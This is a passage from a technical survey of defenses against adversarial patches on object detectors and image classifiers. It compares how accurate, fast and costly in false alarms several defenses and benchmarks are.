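NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet stopped more attacks. One possible reason is that IoU, the usual measure of mask accuracy, falls both when a mask misses part of the patch and when it covers background, but these errors can affect the detector very differently.

Suppose a patch has 2,500 pixels. A mask that covers the whole patch and 7,500 pixels of wall removes the attack completely, but its IoU is only 25%. A mask that covers 1,500 patch pixels and nothing else has an IoU of 60%, but the 1,000 patch pixels it leaves may still fool the detector. Against patches made with the method of Thys and colleagues, NAPGuard had an IoU of 65% and NutNet only 21%, but their APs were close, at 74.4 and 72.3.

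Zheng and colleagues calculated IoU both by pooling the pixels of all images and by averaging the scores of individual images. Pooling gives large patches more weight. If a defense masks 9,000 of the 10,000 patch pixels in one image, 100 of the 400 in another, and no background, the pooled IoU is 87.5% and the average is 57.5%. PAD's pooled score was lower than its average because it masked large areas of background. Comparing the two scores can therefore help a defender spot excessive masking.

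Defenses located larger patches more accurately, but AP after the defense was lower with larger patches than with smaller ones. One likely reason is that even a perfect mask over a large patch hides much of the person. A defender can check this by pasting a plain grey square of the same size onto the person and running the detector without a defense. If AP falls by a similar amount, most of the loss comes from covering the person.

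### Printed patches in front of a camera

For their physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and captured 540 frames with a phone, at distances of 3 to 9 metres, under five light levels, and at angles up to 90 degrees to either side. Defenses did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks and improved the defenses.

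Most defenses that did well on digital images also did well here. PAD was the main exception because it tended to mask people along with printed patches. A possible explanation is that PAD relies more on mutual information when a patch is printed, and textured clothing can also raise that signal. PAD may then black out the entire person.

The test averages 18 frames per patch, too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle. It is stronger evidence for the broad finding about PAD than for a precise ranking of defenses with similar scores.

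### What APRICOT, REAP and PADetBench can show

Three other public tests cover conditions that this benchmark leaves out or has few examples of. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) contains photographs of printed patches in public places. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) digitally adds patches to real photographs of traffic signs, matching the angle and lighting of each sign. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a driving simulator to repeat the same scene with different patches.

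| | APRICOT | REAP | PADetBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Real | Real | Simulated |
| Size | 1,011 photographs of 60 patches | 14,651 signs in 8,433 images | 23 attacks on 48 detectors |
| Attacker's goal | Make the detector report an absent object | Hide a sign or change its label | Mainly hide vehicles and people |
| Adding a new patch | Requires printing and new photographs | Attacker can optimize it through the rendering | Requires importing it into the simulator |

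For APRICOT, 20 volunteers photographed the patches with their phones. The patches caused false detections less often in these photographs than when pasted into digital images. The rate fell from 77% to 38% for Faster R-CNN, from 65% to 17% for SSD and from 76% to 31% for RetinaNet.

Patch size explains part of the drop. The pasted patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, while a photographed patch usually covered about 2%. Among patches covering less than 10%, those made for Faster R-CNN fooled it in 80% of digital images and 41% of photographs, but even here the photographed patches were probably smaller.

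APRICOT can be used to test whether a defense stops false detections from real prints, but not whether it harms other detections, because Braunegg and colleagues did not label the ordinary objects. A network trained to find adversarial patches reached an average precision of 94.3 in finding the patches, and one trained on squares and circles of random noise reached 93.6. Both may have learned to find colourful, textured shapes, since most of the confident false alarms were colourful objects with a lot of texture.

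REAP adjusts the brightness and contrast of each patch with the formula

P' = αP + β

where P is a pixel's original value, and α and β come from the light on the real sign. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, white becomes 0.6 and black becomes 0.1, which halves the contrast. Hingun and colleagues checked the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs, which show 11 real signs with and without a patch in four scenes.

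This realism weakened the attacks. When the team pasted synthetic signs with a 10-inch square patch into street scenes, the patch made Faster R-CNN miss or mislabel 73.1% of the signs it had previously detected. On real signs with realistic rendering, the figure was 39.2%. Lighting mattered more than perspective, and the simple test did not reliably predict which signs would be easiest to attack.

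REAP also tested adversarial training. With a 10-inch patch, the ordinary Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of signs and the adversarially trained one missed 3.8%. Two 10×20-inch patches raised these figures to 50.0% and 13.9%. Each patch had to work on a whole class of signs, which limits the attacker. In a version of the test with 11 sign classes, making a separate 10-inch patch for each sign raised the attack's success rate against the adversarially trained detector from 5.1% to 16.0%.

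Two other results make it harder to judge adversarial training. The transformer-based detector DINO missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% with one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the training patches. If it learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, it might also report signs where there are only patches, which this test would not reveal. They also write in their conclusion that adversarial training lowered clean mean AP by about five points, but their results table shows no loss for any of the three detectors.

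PADetBench keeps the weather, camera position and lighting the same for every attack. Most attacks on people had a success rate below 20%, while some attacks on vehicles exceeded 70%. Lian and colleagues define this rate as the relative drop in recall, so a fall from 90% to 72% counts as 20%. They used existing patches instead of optimizing new ones for each of the 48 detectors, so the low rates mainly show how poorly these patches transfer. They did not test patch defenses, but a defender could use the benchmark to measure how distance or weather affects a defense.

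### What empirical defenses cost

The next table shows AP for people on clean images and the running time per image, both from the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. Without a defense, clean AP was 92.70.

| Defense | Clean AP | Time per image | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 92.70 | 44 ms | 23 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 92.69 | 62 ms | 16 |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 71 ms | 14 |
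| Z-Mask | 90.99 | 417 ms | 2.4 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 459 ms | 2.2 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 86.64 | 832 ms | 1.2 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 3.4 s | 0.3 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 12.2 s | 0.08 |
| PAD | 91.41 | About 30 s | 0.03 |

Adversarial YOLO can run faster than the table shows, because the benchmark ran it as a separate patch finder in front of other detectors instead of using one network to detect both patches and objects.

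NutNet's loss averaged 3.3 points but was larger on some detectors. NutNet lowered YOLOv7's clean AP from 95.58 to 87.20. DIFFender lowered Deformable DETR's clean AP from 92.23 to 76.31.

Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on how often patches appear. NutNet raises AP by 45.8 points on attacked images and lowers it by 3.3 on clean ones. As a rough guide, the gain outweighs the loss if more than 3.3 / (3.3 + 45.8) = 6.7% of images contain a patch. For NAPGuard, the threshold is about 0.04%. This calculation weights all errors equally. If missing an attacker is 100 times as serious as an ordinary miss, NutNet's threshold falls to about 0.07%.

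### What certified classifiers cost

Certified defenses for classifiers vary even more in clean accuracy. The table gives their accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs when they are set up for a patch covering 2% of the image. The figures for PatchCURE and the smoothed transformers come from Zhou and colleagues, and the rest come from Lyu and colleagues. A pass means running the network once.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Work per image |
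|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4% | 224 passes, one per band |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 1 pass |
| PatchGuard with 17-pixel fields | 54.6% | 1 pass |
| Smoothed vision transformers | 69.3–71.4% | Up to 224 shortened passes |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 1 pass through the early layers, several through the later ones |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet | 81.6% | 36 to 666 passes |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 36 to 666 passes |

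The ResNet scored 82.3% without a defense and the vision transformer 84.8%, and PatchCleanser lowered each score by less than one percentage point. Xiang and colleagues describe it as the first certified defense with clean accuracy comparable to leading undefended models. Methods that base each vote on a small region score much lower.

PatchCleanser achieves its accuracy by running the classifier many times on each image. It needs 36 passes when the predictions for all the masked copies agree, and more when they disagree. An attacked image can therefore take longer than a clean one, so the defender has to plan for the slowest case.

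According to *PatchCURE*, many certified defenses need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. PatchCURE's fastest version runs at about the same speed as an undefended vision transformer, and its clean and certified accuracy are 16 to 23 percentage points higher than those of earlier defenses of similar speed.

Checking certificates also takes time. Zhou and colleagues report that MRCert took 34 hours to check the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image. They cite 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser and 41 for CrossCert. PatchCleanser's check runs on labelled test images before deployment, so it does not slow the working system. MRCert is mainly meant to certify new images as they arrive, so a delay of more than two seconds per image matters.

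### Fitting a defense into 33 milliseconds

A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. None of the nine empirical defenses in the benchmark runs that fast, although Segment and Complete comes close at 44 milliseconds. Faster hardware could bring defenses under the limit, but the detector also has to run within those 33 milliseconds.

Defenses that change the network itself fit more easily in the time available. Adversarial training adds no running time, and Feature Norm Clipping adds about 5% on ResNet-50. PatchGuard and the fastest PatchCURE also take about as long as an ordinary classifier. PatchCleanser would fit only if it could classify each of its 36 masked images in less than 0.9 milliseconds. A small classifier on a powerful graphics processor may manage this, because the processor can classify many masked images at once. To check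 all 666 mask combinations, PatchCleanser would have to classify each one in 0.05 milliseconds.

*PatchBlock* (2026) presents a defense for small devices that measures mutual information between image regions. Comparing only nearby regions cut this step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop. The main processor runs the defense on batches of two to four images before the graphics processor runs the model. Batching reduces the time either processor is idle, and running steps at the same time can increase the number of frames processed per second.

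If the defense takes 60 milliseconds per frame and the detector takes 20, running them in turn handles 12.5 frames per second. If the defense works on the next frame while the detector processes the current one, the rate rises to 16.7. Running the defense on two processor cores, each taking every other frame, would raise it to 33, which is enough for the camera.

Each frame still takes at least 80 milliseconds from capture to answer. Batching frames adds to this delay, since the first frame in a batch of four waits 100 milliseconds for the last. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 1.4 metres in those 100 milliseconds. Batching therefore suits recorded video and surveillance better than emergency braking.

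The defender can also check only some frames. NutNet takes 71 milliseconds per image, so it can check every third frame if it has its own processor. If it shares a processor with a detector that takes 20 milliseconds, it has only 13 milliseconds per frame and can check one frame in six. PAD could check one frame in 900, or one every 30 seconds, so someone could walk past the camera without appearing in any checked frame.

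Skipping frames is less risky against hiding attacks if the system tracks people between checks, because the tracker can keep a person found in a checked frame for the next few frames. Appearing attacks are harder to handle, because a false obstacle in one unchecked frame could make a car brake. The system could wait for a checked frame to confirm a new object, but this would also delay its response to real obstacles.

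### False alarms over an hour of video

An hour of clean video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 frames. In the tests by Feng and colleagues described earlier, Segment and Complete had a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, which would mean 432 false alarms an hour. The canary and woodpecker together had a rate of 5.5%, which would mean 5,940 an hour.

Most alarms can be false even when the defense detects nearly every patch. Suppose a patch is in view for ten seconds during the hour, and the defense detects it in 95% of those 300 frames. That produces 285 correct alarms, while a 1% false alarm rate on the remaining frames produces 1,077 false ones, so about one alarm in five is real.

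Consecutive frames look alike, so false alarms tend to come in groups. A patterned shirt may trigger an alarm in every frame until its wearer leaves. If each group lasts two seconds, the 1,080 false alarms amount to 18 interruptions an hour.

Requiring alarms in three consecutive frames would filter out isolated errors but not the patterned shirt, which would still trigger an alarm every time. If errors were independent, a 1% rate would produce false alarms in all three given frames once in a million cases, or about once every nine hours of video. Checking five frames per second instead of 30 would lower the number of false alarms from 1,080 to 180 an hour, but it might not reduce interruptions, since each shirt could still trigger an alarm.

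Clean AP for people does not measure this problem. A mask on an empty wall may leave AP unchanged but still trigger an alarm, so the defender has to count alarms on video from the intended site. Even with no false alarms on 1,000 independent images, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%, which still allows 324 false alarms an hour. Showing that the rate is below one an hour would take about 324,000 independent frames without a false alarm. Three hours of video contain that many frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the recordings need to cover many more hours and different weather, lighting and crowds.
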